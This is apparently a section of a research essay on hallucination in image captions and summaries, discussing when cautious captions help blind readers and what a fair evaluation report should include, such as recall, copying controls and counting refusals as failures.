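### When caution is worth it

Some readers, such as blind people, who cannot check a caption against the photo, may prefer the cautious caption's four reliable objects to the detailed caption's eight doubtful ones. In the example with ten objects, the detailed caption adds two correct objects and two false ones, so it is better only if a false object does less harm than a correct one does good. For someone who acts on the description, a false object could easily be worse than a missing one.

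But this depends on what the caption leaves out. A cautious caption that omits an approaching car is dangerous, and the reader has no way of knowing that something is missing. Nearly all the summaries of the crash videos omitted the collision itself. A general preference for saying less therefore doesn't suit every blind reader, or the same reader in every situation.

Developers could let users choose how cautious descriptions are by letting them adjust the constant that Lee adds to the end token, or a detector's threshold. A user could then ask for a short, reliable description first, then a fuller one with doubts marked. Preference training builds one level of caution into the model, and Lee's attempts to make the trained models say more show how hard that is to undo.

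### What a fair report includes

A report on a new method should give both the hallucination rate and the share of relevant content that the output conveys. That share can be object recall for captions, and for summaries it could be the share of key facts from the source. Yona and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve of errors against useful answers instead of one chosen setting. A method is better only if it conveys more relevant content at the same error rate. For captions, Lee's early-stopping test provides an easy-to-run baseline.

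For text, the report should also state how much the model copies, and include either a control that copies just as much or a separate error rate for sentences the model wrote itself. Refusals, empty captions and broken sentences should count as failures, because leaving them out rewards a method for producing them. People should read a sample for fluency and missing content, since most detectors check neither.

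Finally, researchers should test the changed model on other tasks where the original model does clearly better than guessing. They should also state which readers the method is for and how much worse a false detail is for them than a missing one. Without that information, it's impossible to judge whether avoiding eleven points of hallucination is worth losing twelve points of recall.
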